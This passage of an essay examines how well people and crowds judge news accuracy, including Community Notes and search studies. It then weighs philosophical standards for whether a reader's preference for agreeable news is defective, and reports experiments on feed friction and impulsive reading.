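Aslett and colleagues attribute the effect to data voids, topics on which a search engine finds little except unreliable sources. One article in experiment 5 claimed that lockdowns and vaccine mandates could cause an "engineered famine". Of the searches for "engineered famine", 63% returned an unreliable site, compared with none of the searches that included "famine" without "engineered". Reputable outlets don't use the phrase, so people who copied it into a search found other websites repeating the story. Searching increased belief in false articles among people whose results included many unreliable sites, but had no detectable effect among those who saw only very reliable ones. The researchers did not assign the results at random, so people who got unreliable results may have differed in other ways.

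*Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the searches from experiment 5 and found the same pattern in more detail. People who ended up believing a false article had used more words from its headline in their searches. Those who recognized it as false had made more searches, 1.8 on average compared with 1.5, and their later searches tended to bring up better sources.

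Other experiments on searching have had mixed results. Bouleimen, Luceri and colleagues (2023), in *Online search is more likely to lead youth to validate true news*, studied 183 Swiss and Italian students who looked up at least one of six news items. Searching greatly improved their judgments of the true items but did not significantly change their judgments of the false ones. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 participants found misleading videos less credible after searching. Neither experiment repeated Aslett and colleagues' design, which used popular articles a day or two old, so the increase in belief in false news they found may be specific to that kind of story. *Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news*, by an overlapping team, again found that searching increased belief in both true and false news. But people were better at telling true news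 from false when they could see the full article instead of only its headline and opening, and when they knew the source.

### Pooling many people's judgments

A platform can combine the judgments of many readers. In the illustration, Ruth judges 70% of headlines correctly. If 15 readers like her judged each headline independently, the majority would be right 95% of the time. But pooling helps only if most of the readers are more likely to be right than wrong. On a deceptive headline that each reader has a 40% chance of judging correctly, the majority would be right only 21% of the time. The readers must also make different mistakes. Fifteen members of Ruth's party might all reject the same true story, so the crowd needs people from both parties.

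In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) had liberal, moderate and conservative workers on an online job site rate how misleading 368 articles were on a seven-point scale. Some workers only read the article, some also had to search for evidence and submit the best link they found, and some reviewed links that other workers had submitted. Four journalists rated the same articles. The average rating of sixteen or more workers who had searched for evidence matched a journalist's rating more closely than the average rating of the three other journalists did.

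Searching also reduced the disagreement between liberals and conservatives. This seems to conflict with Aslett and colleagues' results, but both can be true. Resnick and colleagues measured whether the crowd ranked the articles correctly, which it can do even if searching has made everyone slightly more trusting of every article. Their workers also had to produce a link, and rated most of the articles weeks or months after publication, when more evidence may have been available.

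Timing may also explain why two earlier studies described by Resnick and colleagues disagreed. Allen and colleagues found that lay people identified misinformation well from only the headlines and opening lines of articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. Godel and colleagues found that crowds did worse than a single journalist when they judged articles soon after publication. So the case for crowds is weaker for new stories. Even for the crowds that searched, success meant predicting what a journalist would say. Resnick and colleagues' workers had also passed quizzes on the instructions and on politics.

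### Community Notes

X, formerly Twitter, pools users' judgments on a large scale through Community Notes. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, other volunteers rate the notes, and X shows one to everyone only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Meta adopted X's published algorithm in 2025, when it ended its fact-checking program in the United States.

Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the main formula for predicting how a user u will rate a note n:

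predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the average rating, iᵤ is how generously the user rates notes, and fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the user and the note on a single scale that the software infers from past ratings. If Ruth likes a note because it attacks the other party, the last term accounts for her approval. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness apart from politics, and it has to reach 0.40 before X publishes the note.

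The published notes seem to be accurate. Laprevotte cites research in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate, and other work in which notes and fact-checkers agreed far more often than they disagreed. But the volunteers who write the notes often rely on what professional fact-checkers have published, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025).

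X publishes only about 9% of its users' notes, on average 26 hours after the post, and Meta publishes 6%. By the time a note appears, a post has typically had about 80% of its engagement. Professional fact-checkers are probably slower. During the 2022 midterm elections in the United States, the median fact-check came out four days after a false story first appeared, although X's delay is measured from the individual post rather than from the start of the story.

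Much of the delay comes from a safeguard that stops a few enthusiasts from getting a note published. The formula treats every note as if it had already received about nine ratings of zero. A note whose ratings average 0.5, after allowing for raters' generosity and viewpoint, needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40, while one that averages 0.6 needs 18. Laprevotte looked at about 530,000 unpublished notes that met the main formula's other requirements and found that a third would pass if they received enough further ratings of the same quality. Many of these notes stop receiving ratings within a day. X now lets AI systems write notes, but more notes will not help much while there are too few ratings.

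Because X requires opponents to agree, it doesn't show a note that the two sides rate differently, even if the note is correct. The high accuracy of published notes therefore applies only to questions where people with different politics could agree. In simulations that Laprevotte cites, a coordinated group of 5% to 20% of raters could also suppress helpful notes.

### Claims, sources and whom to trust

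In all these tests, people judge particular claims. Ruth could also judge the newspaper that publishes a claim, or decide whose opinion of newspapers to trust. Someone who is bad at judging claims may still be able to do the other two.

People judge sources fairly well. Pfänder and Altay cite research in the United States and Europe in which the public's trust in news outlets correlated strongly with fact-checkers' ratings, though people can still misjudge particular outlets. Platforms can also rate sources more easily than claims, because one rating applies to all of a publisher's articles. Moehring (2023), in *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, estimated the effects of using such ratings to rank posts in Reddit's largest politics forum. Ranking purely for each user's engagement pushed people who favored less credible publishers further toward them. A ranking that also weighted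 publishers' credibility ratings raised credible publishers' share of the average user's engagement by 6.8 percentage points and reduced total engagement by 2.0%.

But low-quality outlets often publish true stories, and even a good outlet can publish a false one. In Aslett and colleagues' first experiment, participants made 2,782 judgments of true articles from low-quality outlets and 2,275 judgments of false or misleading articles from any outlet. A platform that demoted the low-quality outlets would have buried many accurate popular stories.

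People need less knowledge of a subject to decide whom to trust than to judge a claim themselves. Ruth can't evaluate a vaccine trial, but she can ask her doctor. She can also trust the wrong person, or wrongly trust her own judgment. Aslett and colleagues note that the conspiracy movement QAnon tells its followers to "do the research", which leads them to search for claims they are badly placed to judge. Crowds may also favor some experts over others. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) cites a finding that crowds' credibility ratings match those of journalism experts more closely than those of science experts, so a crowd that does well on political news may do less well on medicine.

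### Would a corrector judge better?

The objection works only if whoever corrects the feed judges better than the users. A panel of professionals probably judges better than one user acting alone. In Aslett and colleagues' first experiment, people who had not been encouraged to search called false or misleading articles true in about 30% of their answers. But the panel could not have done worse than the users, because an article counted as false or misleading only if that was the panel's most common verdict.

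The fact-checkers often disagreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect (Fleiss' kappa). If they chose "true", "false or misleading" and "could not determine" about as often as those were the final verdicts in the first experiment, two of them would agree on roughly 71% of articles, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers kept only the articles whose verdict would stand if one fact-checker changed their mind, searching still increased belief in false articles, but the increase was no longer significant in two of four experiments.

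Experts may find it easier to agree about sources. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), specialists assessed answers that AI systems gave to questions about the news. On a similar scale (Krippendorff's alpha), their agreement was 0.83 when they classified the type of source an answer cited, such as scholarly or commercial, and 0.69 when they judged whether the source was a state-controlled outlet. Both tasks are simpler than deciding whether a source is reliable, so experts would probably agree less about which publishers a platform should demote.

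Wilde and colleagues also built AI judges to apply the specialists' standards to far more material than people could review. Such a judge could check a new post long before 36 volunteers had rated a note on it. But its developers test it against the specialists' verdicts. Where the specialists disagree, a high score means only that its verdicts match those of whoever settled the dispute.

On this evidence, people can usually tell true news from well-known falsehoods, and a balanced crowd that looks for evidence can do about as well as a few journalists. The objection is stronger for a single user reading fresh political news, because she believes more falsehoods there and doubts true stories that favor her opponents. Professionals also disagree about these stories, and volunteers are too slow to check them. A platform that wanted to correct Ruth's feed in the first few hours would often have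 to judge stories by their source's reputation, and would demote accurate stories along with false ones.

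## What would make a preference for vindication a bad one?

Suppose Ruth tells the platform that she wants only articles that agree with her about politics. People ordinarily decide for themselves what to read, so anyone who wants to set her request aside has to show that her preference is defective. Philosophers and economists have proposed several standards for judging preferences, and Ruth's meets some and fails others.

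### False beliefs and missing information

The least controversial standard is that a preference should count for less if it rests on a false belief. Ruth wants articles that support her views partly because she thinks her side's newspapers make fewer mistakes. If they don't, that part of her preference is unfounded.

In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi calls the preferences people show in their behavior "manifest". Their "true" preferences are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a suitable state of mind. He thinks only true preferences should count when we judge what is good for society. But he also holds that only a person's own preferences can settle what is good for her. On his view, Ruth's taste can be bad for her only if it conflicts with something she wants at a deeper level.

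By this standard, a preference is defective only to the extent that it depends on a mistake. Dorison and colleagues corrected one such mistake, about how unpleasant opposing views would be, and most of the selective exposure remained. The rest may depend on other mistakes, or it may not depend on a mistake at all.

The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a more demanding test, which he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly confronts her desire with the relevant information. According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Brandt counted a desire as irrational only to the extent that this exposure would weaken it. If Ruth spent a month of evenings studying a fair list of what her feed had left out and still wanted the same feed, her taste would pass, even if it survived only because it was too ingrained to change.

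Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), imagines a fully informed and rational version of a person and asks what that version would want the actual person to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything about Lonnie's body and circumstances, would want him to want clear fluids. On Railton's view, clear fluids are therefore good for Lonnie, even though he finds them distasteful.

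The test is what Ruth-Plus would want for Ruth, who has a job, a temper and only twenty minutes to read before bed. Ruth-Plus would not want a feed for herself, because she already knows everything in the news. She might want Ruth to see the opposing article about the school budget, because Ruth is about to vote on it, but be content for Ruth to enjoy friendly articles on everything else. Brandt's test could give a different answer, because knowing everything might remove Ruth-Plus's own desire for friendly articles, which she would find dull, even if she still wanted Ruth to enjoy them.

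### Desires a person disowns

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but wants not to want it, and Frankfurt thought the desire for the drug is in a sense not fully the addict's own. Ruth may disown her appetite for outrage, since she regretted clicking on the outrage story, but she is quite happy to like agreement.

It isn't obvious why the desire about desires should take priority. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) notes Michael Smith's argument that theories which base reasons on desires have no rationale for favoring second-order desires over whichever desire is stronger. People may also disown harmless tastes. A commenter on Vendrov and Nixon's essay worried that users who judged their feeds in retrospect would remove all the "unvirtuous fun", then quit the product because it had become boring. If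 Ruth's friends all professed to read both sides, she might be ashamed of her feed without having any better reason to change it.

### Sour grapes

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes*, Jon Elster calls a preference like this adaptive, meaning that the person has unknowingly adjusted what she wants to what she can get. It would be odd to justify keeping the grapes from the fox by saying that he doesn't want them.

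Ruth may be in the fox's position. If her feed has shown her mostly angry articles from the other side, she may have concluded that the other side's journalism isn't worth reading. Elster says that a want can't be the product of necessity if the person is free to do otherwise and knows it. Ruth is free to follow any newspaper she likes, but she meets Elster's condition only if she knows that the other side has newspapers worth following.

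Elster also distinguishes adaptation from learning. In his example, a farm laborer who prefers the countryside moves to the city and comes to prefer the city. If he would prefer the countryside again after moving back, he has only been adapting to wherever he lives. If he would still prefer the city, he has probably learned something. A platform could run the same test by giving Ruth a month of good articles from the other side and then taking them away. If she went on asking for them, she would have learned what she was missing. If her old taste returned with her old feed, that taste would look adaptive. Elster points out that the test isn't conclusive, because some addictions also persist after a person returns to the original situation.

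### Preferences aimed against others

Harsanyi excludes some preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even when they are fully informed. In his view, our duties to other people come from general goodwill toward them, and goodwill toward one person can't oblige us to help him hurt someone else out of spite.

Wanting to see the other party humiliated may be malicious, while wanting to read that one is right about a tax is not. A feed that Ruth called "articles that agree with me" would probably contain plenty of articles that satisfy both desires. But it is hard to tell malice from ordinary indignation by looking at clicks. A reader who wants evidence that a minister took bribes may be angry at the minister and still be acting as a good citizen.

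### People who know both sides

John Stuart Mill wrote that one pleasure is more desirable than another if almost everyone who has experienced both prefers it, leaving aside any feeling of moral obligation. Sobel describes a version for a single person, in which the better option for her is the one she would prefer for its own sake if she were fully acquainted with both.

The two versions can give different results for Ruth. Most people who have lived with both a one-sided feed and a mixed one might prefer the mixed one, while Ruth might try both and go back to her one-sided feed. Elster likewise gives more weight to the preferences of people who know both alternatives, by which he means the people concerned, not some superior body. He suggests letting people try new options without committing themselves. But he doubts that more experience is always better. People who spent every second year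 in the countryside, he argues, would make a better-informed choice about where to live but have "less character".

### What the standards say about Ruth

The table is based on the assumptions that Ruth's newspapers are less accurate than she thinks, that she would still enjoy articles that agree with her if she knew this, and that she has seen few good articles from the other side.

| Reason for calling a preference defective | Ruth's wish for agreement |
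|---|---|
| It rests on a false belief | Partly defective |
| It would fade if she confronted the facts (Brandt) | Not defective |
| Her fully informed self would not want her to have it (Railton) | Defective for news that bears on her decisions |
| She disowns it on reflection (Frankfurt) | Not defective |
| It adapted to poor options (Elster) | Unknown until someone offers her better ones |
| It is aimed against others (Harsanyi) | Not defective, though her taste for opponents' humiliation may be |
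| People who know both alternatives would choose otherwise (Mill) | Depends on whether the judge is Ruth or the majority |

Disliking Ruth's preference does not make it a bad one. Railton thinks that when an end repels us, it is better to call it immoral or ugly than to insist that it could never be part of anyone's good, since some people may by nature need unappetizing things to flourish. The standard example of an odd but harmless end is John Rawls's man who devotes his life to counting blades of grass. In the version in Routledge's *Wellbeing, welfare, utility and quality of life*, he accepts that nobody is interested and that the information is useless, and he makes no logical error, so his desire passes Brandt's test.

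Routledge concludes that a desire isn't worth satisfying just because it would persist once the person knew the facts. A critic of Ruth could go further and hold that some things, such as understanding one's society, are good for people whether they want them or not. The philosopher G. E. Moore held a view of this kind. Harsanyi objects that Moore had no clear way to identify which states of mind have such worth, and no way to show that people who don't pursue them ought to. A critic who follows Moore also has to explain why understanding politics is good for people regardless of what they want, but the football fan's understanding of his team's defeats is not.

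Harsanyi thinks free choice has a value of its own. He was defending people's right to read a book for entertainment when they could be doing something more useful, but his argument could also apply to news feeds. Suppose an evening with a mixed feed is worth 10 and an evening with Ruth's feed is worth 8. If choosing for herself is worth 3, she does nothing wrong by choosing her own feed, because 8 + 3 is more than 10.

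Several of the standards also support Christiano's proposal. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*, describe considered preferences as the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. A platform that followed Ruth's preferences in this sense would already have corrected her mistaken trust in her newspapers, shown her better articles from the other side and ignored clicks she regrets, all without overriding her considered judgment. To justify overriding it, a critic would have to identify a fault that would remain after these changes, such as malice, or appeal to what other people would choose or to what Ruth would want if she knew far more than anyone could tell her.

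### Whether a fully informed self has authority

The appeal to full information is the most ambitious of these, and philosophers have criticized it on several grounds. Norlin (1995) reviews a paper by Connie Rosati and sets out two of her arguments.

Rosati mainly objects that a person's good has to connect with what she cares about, and an ideal adviser may care about different things. To understand how Ruth's opponents feel about the articles she shares, Ruth-Plus would have to empathize with them, and might then want Ruth to read her opponents more generously. If Ruth doesn't share this empathy, the advice may not matter to her. Norlin compares this to a person who hates chocolate, who has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her is obsessed with it.

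Rosati also doubts that such an adviser is possible. Some choices, unlike choosing an ice cream, determine which sensibilities you develop. To appreciate both a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness, the adviser would have to be so changeable that she had no settled personality from which to prefer either.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, also calls the approach unworkable. A summary on LessWrong, *Against utilitarianism*, describes two ways an adviser might sample different lives. If she lives them one after another, the earlier ones affect how she experiences the later ones. For example, if Ruth reads the other side for a year and then stops, she won't find out what it is like never to have read it. If the adviser instead forgets each life before starting the next, her verdicts may contradict one another when she remembers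 all the lives.

Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that the ideal adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. He adds that the arguments apply to theories on which the adviser knows everything, and that Rosati might accept a theory on which the adviser knows only as much as the person is capable of knowing. The summary on LessWrong makes a similar point about Sobel, whose argument is no longer convincing if an adviser may sometimes be wrong. The considered judgment that Christiano's proposal needs requires only adequate information, so these objections mostly don't apply to it. They are a bigger problem for a critic who wants to overrule the Ruth who has heard the facts by appealing to a Ruth who knows everything.

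David Enoch raises a further challenge, which would apply even to modest improvements in a person's information. Replacing a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be nothing to correct. Enoch thinks the same is true of desires. If something is good for Ruth because she wants it, it is unclear why anyone should improve her wants before counting them, unless something else already determines what is good for her.

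In 2009 Sobel, who had attacked full information in 1994, answered Enoch by comparing an informed desire to a careful tasting. Someone who wants to know which ice cream she likes best should rinse her mouth before each taste, so that she responds to the ice cream and not to her toothpaste. Rinsing doesn't assume that one flavor is best independently of her liking it. Similarly, telling Ruth that a quotation is false lets her respond to the story actually in front of her.

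Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that what we could reasonably want ourselves to desire if we were fully informed doesn't match what we intuitively count as our well-being. But Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, maintains that theories based on informed preferences are more plausible than their critics allow. Theorists can also idealize things other than information. *On the limits of idealized values* mentions vivid imagination, the removal of biases and the outcome of a long process of reflection or negotiation, and Ruth might want something different under each.

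### The inner rational agent

Many behavioral economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticize this method in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They say it treats a human being as a rational agent inside a psychological shell, and assumes that removing the shell's distortions would uncover a complete and consistent set of preferences.

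In one experiment that Infante and colleagues discuss, students who had been given a coffee mug would typically sell it for $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but nothing in psychology shows which figure is the mistake. In another example, Joe chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria, and takes whichever is at the front. Infante and colleagues imagine a SuperReasoner who has Joe's feelings but unlimited information, attention, intelligence and self-control. The SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. He may still be unable to say which is better overall, and feel drawn to whichever is at the front.

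Ranking a feed means deciding what to put first. If Ruth reads whichever article is at the top, whether it agrees with her or not, there may be no hidden preference for the platform to find. In that case neither order is against her wishes, and a critic of either one can't claim to be restoring what she really wanted.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more for the same electricity because the tariffs are confusing. Taking a doctored quotation for a real one is a mistake of that kind. A liking for agreement is closer to a taste, like a liking for cake, than to a mistake.

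Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, replies that economists can purify preferences without assuming an inner agent if they rely on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. If Ruth wants an accurate picture of the tax but also wants to read only one side of it, two things she actually wants are in conflict. But consistency alone doesn't determine which one she should give up.

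### Wanting one's beliefs to be true

One argument is meant to settle that conflict for every reader of news. To believe something is to take it to be true, so nobody can sincerely think "the mayor took a bribe, but it isn't true that he did". According to the argument, it follows that anyone who believes something wants the belief to be true, and that a reader who picks her sources for comfort defeats her own aim.

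Wanting a belief to be true means wanting to hold it only if it is true. It doesn't mean hoping that the world is as one believes, since someone who believes that her house has burned down hopes she is wrong. Understood this way, the argument is attractive because it criticizes Ruth by a standard she already accepts, without appealing to an ideal adviser or an inner agent.

Suppose a user thinks it 80% likely that the mayor took a bribe, and she follows a website that would report the bribe whether or not it happened. The report should leave her at 80%. If she treats the website as an ordinary source that is right three times out of four, she will move to 92%, and to 97% after a second such report, even though neither report is evidence that the mayor took a bribe.

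The argument applies to Ruth because she chose the website for comfort and then used it as evidence. It doesn't apply to everyone who reads news from their own side. A reader who picks a friendly newspaper because she thinks it is reliable is trying to find the truth, even if she does it badly. The voter in Wu's model does best by subscribing to an outlet that leans her way.

Wanting one's beliefs to be true is also different from wanting more true beliefs. The football fan who skips reports of defeats doesn't believe anything false about the defeats. Ruth could likewise read only accurate stories that favor her party, and each belief she took from them would be true. She would be mistaken only if she treated the stories as a fair sample and concluded that her party was nearly always right.

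It also doesn't follow from the nature of belief that she cares about truth more than anything else she wants from the news. Three other readers show how much this matters.

Martin has belonged to the same trade union branch for thirty years. He says openly that he would rather stay one of the group than be right about tariffs, and he wants to read what his friends read. Railton grants that people may pursue some ends, perhaps including religious ones, more successfully without reliable ways of finding things out. If Martin wants to belong, his feed serves him well. But once he notices that he would have believed an article about tariffs whatever the facts were, he can't comfortably go on believing it, and he should trust it less. He can still read it, because he can follow his friends' conversation without being sure that they are right. He may be wrong that his friends care what he reads,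 but that would be an ordinary mistake of fact.

Helen persuaded her husband to have an operation, and he died after it. She reads articles by doctors who recommend the operation, because they reassure her that she gave him good advice. The argument seems to apply especially strongly to her, since the articles comfort her only if she thinks they are true. Yet she has no decision left to make that the opposing evidence could improve. Harsanyi would say that grief is a poor state of mind for rational choice, so her present wishes may not be her true preferences. But a calmer Helen, thinking about what she would need in the first months of grief, might well choose the same articles. Helen-Plus would know all the evidence against the operation and could still want Helen not to look for it. Helen-Plus would give different advice if Helen's sister were considering the same operation.

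Grace taught labor economics for twenty years and knows the case against the minimum wage as well as the people who make it. She supports the minimum wage and now wants to read only people who agree with her. She has studied both sides long enough to be a competent judge in Mill's sense, and another article repeating the opposing case would teach her almost nothing. The argument for reading the other side applies to her only if she knows that case less well than she thinks. She could check by stating it to someone who holds it and asking whether she had left anything out. Her knowledge will also go out of date, and one report of a new study that counted against her view would then do more to make her beliefs accurate than a daily supply of arguments she used to teach.

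## Telling a bad preference from one that is hard to change

Grace has supported the minimum wage for most of her career and will probably never stop. Her preference for reading people who agree with her is therefore hard to change, but that doesn't make it a bad one. We judge a preference to be bad by some standard, such as whether it rests on a false belief, whereas saying that it is hard to change only predicts that an attempt to change it would probably fail.

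A bad preference is easy to confuse with one that is hard to change. A preference that survives every argument can look like an addiction, so a critic may treat its persistence as proof that it is bad. Brandt's test, by contrast, counts a desire as rational if it survives long exposure to the facts. Persistence alone doesn't show whether a preference is good or bad, since either kind can be easy or hard to change.

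| | Easy to change | Entrenched |
|---|---|---|
| Defective | Ruth follows a website she takes for her town's newspaper. A political campaign runs it, and she drops it the day she finds out. | A man has sought out stories that humiliate his opponents for thirty years, and likes them best when the victim suffers most. |
| Not defective | A reader opens whichever weather report is at the top of her feed and would be just as happy with another. | A woman who moved abroad decades ago still starts every morning with the paper from her home town. |

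A platform also needs to know why a preference is hard to change before it can respond sensibly. Suppose Ruth has followed the same partisan page on Facebook for six years. She may have forgotten that she follows it. She may open its posts late at night and regret it in the morning. Her sister may read it too, and unfollowing it would leave them less to talk about. Or Ruth may have thought it over and decided she wants the page. The platform's records could look the same in every case.

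Sometimes the software's recommendations are stuck, rather than the user's preference. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) models a temporary campaign that pushes one kind of content up the rankings. The system learns from how users respond to what they see, and its recommendations can stay different after the campaign ends. If Ruth's feed filled up with election stories in November and is still full of them in March, she may never have acquired a lasting taste for them. The platform could check by deleting what the software learned over that period and seeing whether she looks for such stories again.

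### Friction

Friction is effort, inattention or inertia that keeps people from acting on their preferences. When friction causes a pattern of choice, the pattern is hard to change, but people may prefer something else. We can detect friction by giving people an easy chance to choose again, without telling them anything new, and seeing whether they choose differently. This also remedies the friction without overriding anyone's choice.

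Platforms already offer controls over what appears in a feed, but Vendrov and Nixon argue that almost nobody uses these controls because they take so much effort to set up and manage. A readable list of the interests the software has inferred might be simpler. *CLEAR* (2026), a recommender built around such a list, lets a user remove reality TV and add painting, and uses these corrections in later recommendations.

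Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2026), in *Frictions in News Consumption*, tested how much friction affects which news pages people follow on Facebook. These pages supply about 41% of the news that users see in their feeds. The researchers recruited 3,353 American users through advertisements that did not reveal the study's subject and, with permission, recorded which news pages each user followed.

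Few participants had chosen their pages with much care. Asked how they usually came to follow one, 55% said they had seen someone share a post from it, 17% said Facebook had suggested it, and only 28% said they had gone looking for it. Seventy percent could not remember the last news page they had followed, and of those who thought they could, only 8% named the right one.

The researchers then asked participants to mark their ideal mix of pages on a grid. One axis was slant, which runs from −1 on the left to 1 on the right and depends on the politics of the people who share an outlet's articles. The other was reliability, scored from 0 to 100 by NewsGuard, a company that checks, for example, whether an outlet corrects its errors and discloses who owns it. Participants' actual pages were an average of 0.39 more partisan than their ideals, roughly the distance between MSNBC and *The New York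 Times*, and 15 points less reliable.

They knew fairly well how slanted their pages were, but not how reliable they were. The correlation between belief and fact was 0.61 for slant and 0.19 for reliability. Politics affected their guesses about reliability. For each full point further right they believed an outlet to be, Democrats rated it about 20 points less reliable and Republicans about 17 points more reliable.

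About a week later, the researchers randomly divided the 2,182 participants who returned into five groups. The first group got only a chance to choose their outlets again. They saw twelve outlets they did not follow, from across the political spectrum, and up to twelve that they did, with a button beside each to follow or unfollow it. Nobody urged them to change anything. The second group got the same buttons and information about the outlets' slant, and the third got the buttons and information about the outlets' reliability. The fourth got only the reliability information, and a control group got neither buttons nor information.

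This design distinguishes between two explanations of why people follow the pages they do. If participants had already chosen the pages they wanted, buttons that let them choose again should have changed little, while useful information should have changed a lot. If they had drifted into following their pages, the buttons should have had more effect than the information.

The buttons had a larger effect than the information. Of those given only the chance to re-choose, 71% followed or unfollowed at least one page. That group had added an average of 1.90 pages by the end of the experiment, compared with 0.09 in the group given only information. The table shows how each group differed from the control group. Slant is the distance of a person's average page from the center, so someone who follows equally partisan pages on the left and right scores zero.

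| | Chance to re-choose | Chance plus slant information | Chance plus reliability information | Reliability information only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slant (control group: 0.45) | −0.058 | −0.052 | −0.073 | −0.001 (not significant) |
| Slant four weeks later | −0.049 | −0.050 | −0.069 | −0.005 (not significant) |
| Reliability (control group: 86.5) | +0.5 (not significant) | +0.1 (not significant) | +2.5 | −0.1 (not significant) |
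| Distance from own ideal, in standard deviations | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.00 |

Participants cared enough about reliable news to act on the information when they had an occasion to. The information failed on its own, as the last column shows, but it raised reliability by 2.5 points when participants also had the buttons in front of them, and most of that gain remained four weeks later. If Ruth ignores a warning about her favorite website, she may be attached to the site, or the warning may have reached her when she wasn't thinking about what to follow.

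The effort of clicking can't explain much of this. Braghieri and colleagues estimate that following a page in the ordinary way takes about three seconds, which is worth two and a half cents at the rate they paid participants. People had lacked a prompt to consider whether to follow a page.

Slant fell because participants added pages from the other side. Among participants whose pages had leaned clearly left or right, the share of pages from the opposing side rose from about 2% to about 8%, while the pages they followed were on average no closer to the center than before. In Milli and colleagues' Twitter study, by contrast, users who judged one tweet at a time mostly turned down tweets from their opponents. Choosing a list of outlets is different from judging a single angry tweet. The contrast supports asking users what sort of feed they want instead of adding up their verdicts on single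 stories.

Participants might have made their choices to please the researchers. To check, Braghieri and colleagues gave up their access to another 310 people's pages before those people chose, told them so, and asked for access again four weeks later. Reliability rose by 1.8 points in this group, compared with 2.3 points among those who knew that the researchers could see their choices, and chance could explain the difference. When participants could use the buttons again at the end, they dropped only 5% of the pages they had added, so curiosity is an unlikely explanation too.

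Among participants who let the researchers track their browsing on news sites, following a page more than doubled the chance of visiting its site over the next month, adding about 10.5 percentage points to the control group's 9%.

So a good deal of like-minded following on Facebook comes from friction, and a platform that treats it as taste is mistaken. It is harder to say how much, because one chance to re-choose removed only about an eighth of the slant. The rest may reflect taste, or it may remain because participants could add only what the researchers offered. Given the pages on offer and the number of changes each person made, they moved 56% as far toward their ideal slant as they could have. In the next four weeks, only 6.3% of them added a news outlet that had not been on the researchers' list. So the list mattered, and the researchers had left out the least reliable outlets. A platform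 that offered a partisan list might have moved people just as easily in the other direction.

Moving people closer to their ideals also doesn't necessarily move them closer to balance. Liberals' ideal pages leaned left and conservatives' leaned right, although nearly everyone wanted high reliability. The experiment removed an obstacle to getting the slant people asked for, but it gives no reason to think they asked for the right amount.

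### Habit and weak self-control

Ruth's late-night reading is a different problem, because she regrets it afterward. More buttons might not help her, since she can open the page she regrets with one tap and, if she hides it, restore it just as easily. The evidence for weak self-control is a lasting difference between what someone asks for when calm and what she does when tempted, followed by regret. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that a feed can't infer from behavior whether people want to have the desires they act on, and would almost certainly have to ask them.

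*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows mathematically what goes wrong when a platform relies on behavior alone. It models a user as two selves who share control. Suppose Ruth is reading posts one after another. If a post appeals to her impulsive self, she moves on to the next without considering whether to stop. If it doesn't, her reflective self decides whether to stay. Her reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing that her impulsive self may keep her there.

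The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of a post to the reflective self while she still wants to read.
- W is the value of whatever else she could do in that time.
- q is the chance, after each post, that she still wants another.
- p is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness", as with potato chips.

On an average visit,

posts read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

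value to Ruth = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each line, the term with q covers the posts she wanted to read. The term with p covers the posts she read after she had had enough. Each of those lowers the total value by W because she could have been doing something else. If the total value would be negative, she stays away from the feed.

Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so that Ruth wants to read five posts on an average visit. The table shows what happens as the platform selects posts that are harder to stop reading.

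| Chance that a post hooks her (p) | Posts read | Value to Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

When p reaches 0.9, she reads nearly three times as much as she wanted to and gets a tenth of the value. If p rises slightly more, a visit has negative value for her and she quits. A platform that measured only how much she read would see steady improvement until she left.

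Longer reading can also be good for her. Suppose the platform finds posts that interest her for longer, so that q rises to 8/9 while p stays at zero. She then reads nine posts and gets a value of 18. When q and p are both 0.8, she also reads nine posts but gets a value of 6. The platform therefore can't tell the two feeds apart by how long she stays.

Removing everything tempting would also be wrong, because posts that are hard to put down are sometimes better posts. If v rose from 3 toward 4 as p rose from 0 toward 1, Ruth would do best with p at about 0.55, where a visit is worth 11.5 to her instead of 10. Kleinberg and colleagues compare feeds to food. A host can safely refill an empty salad bowl, but a guest who has finished the chips may hope the host will put them out of reach.

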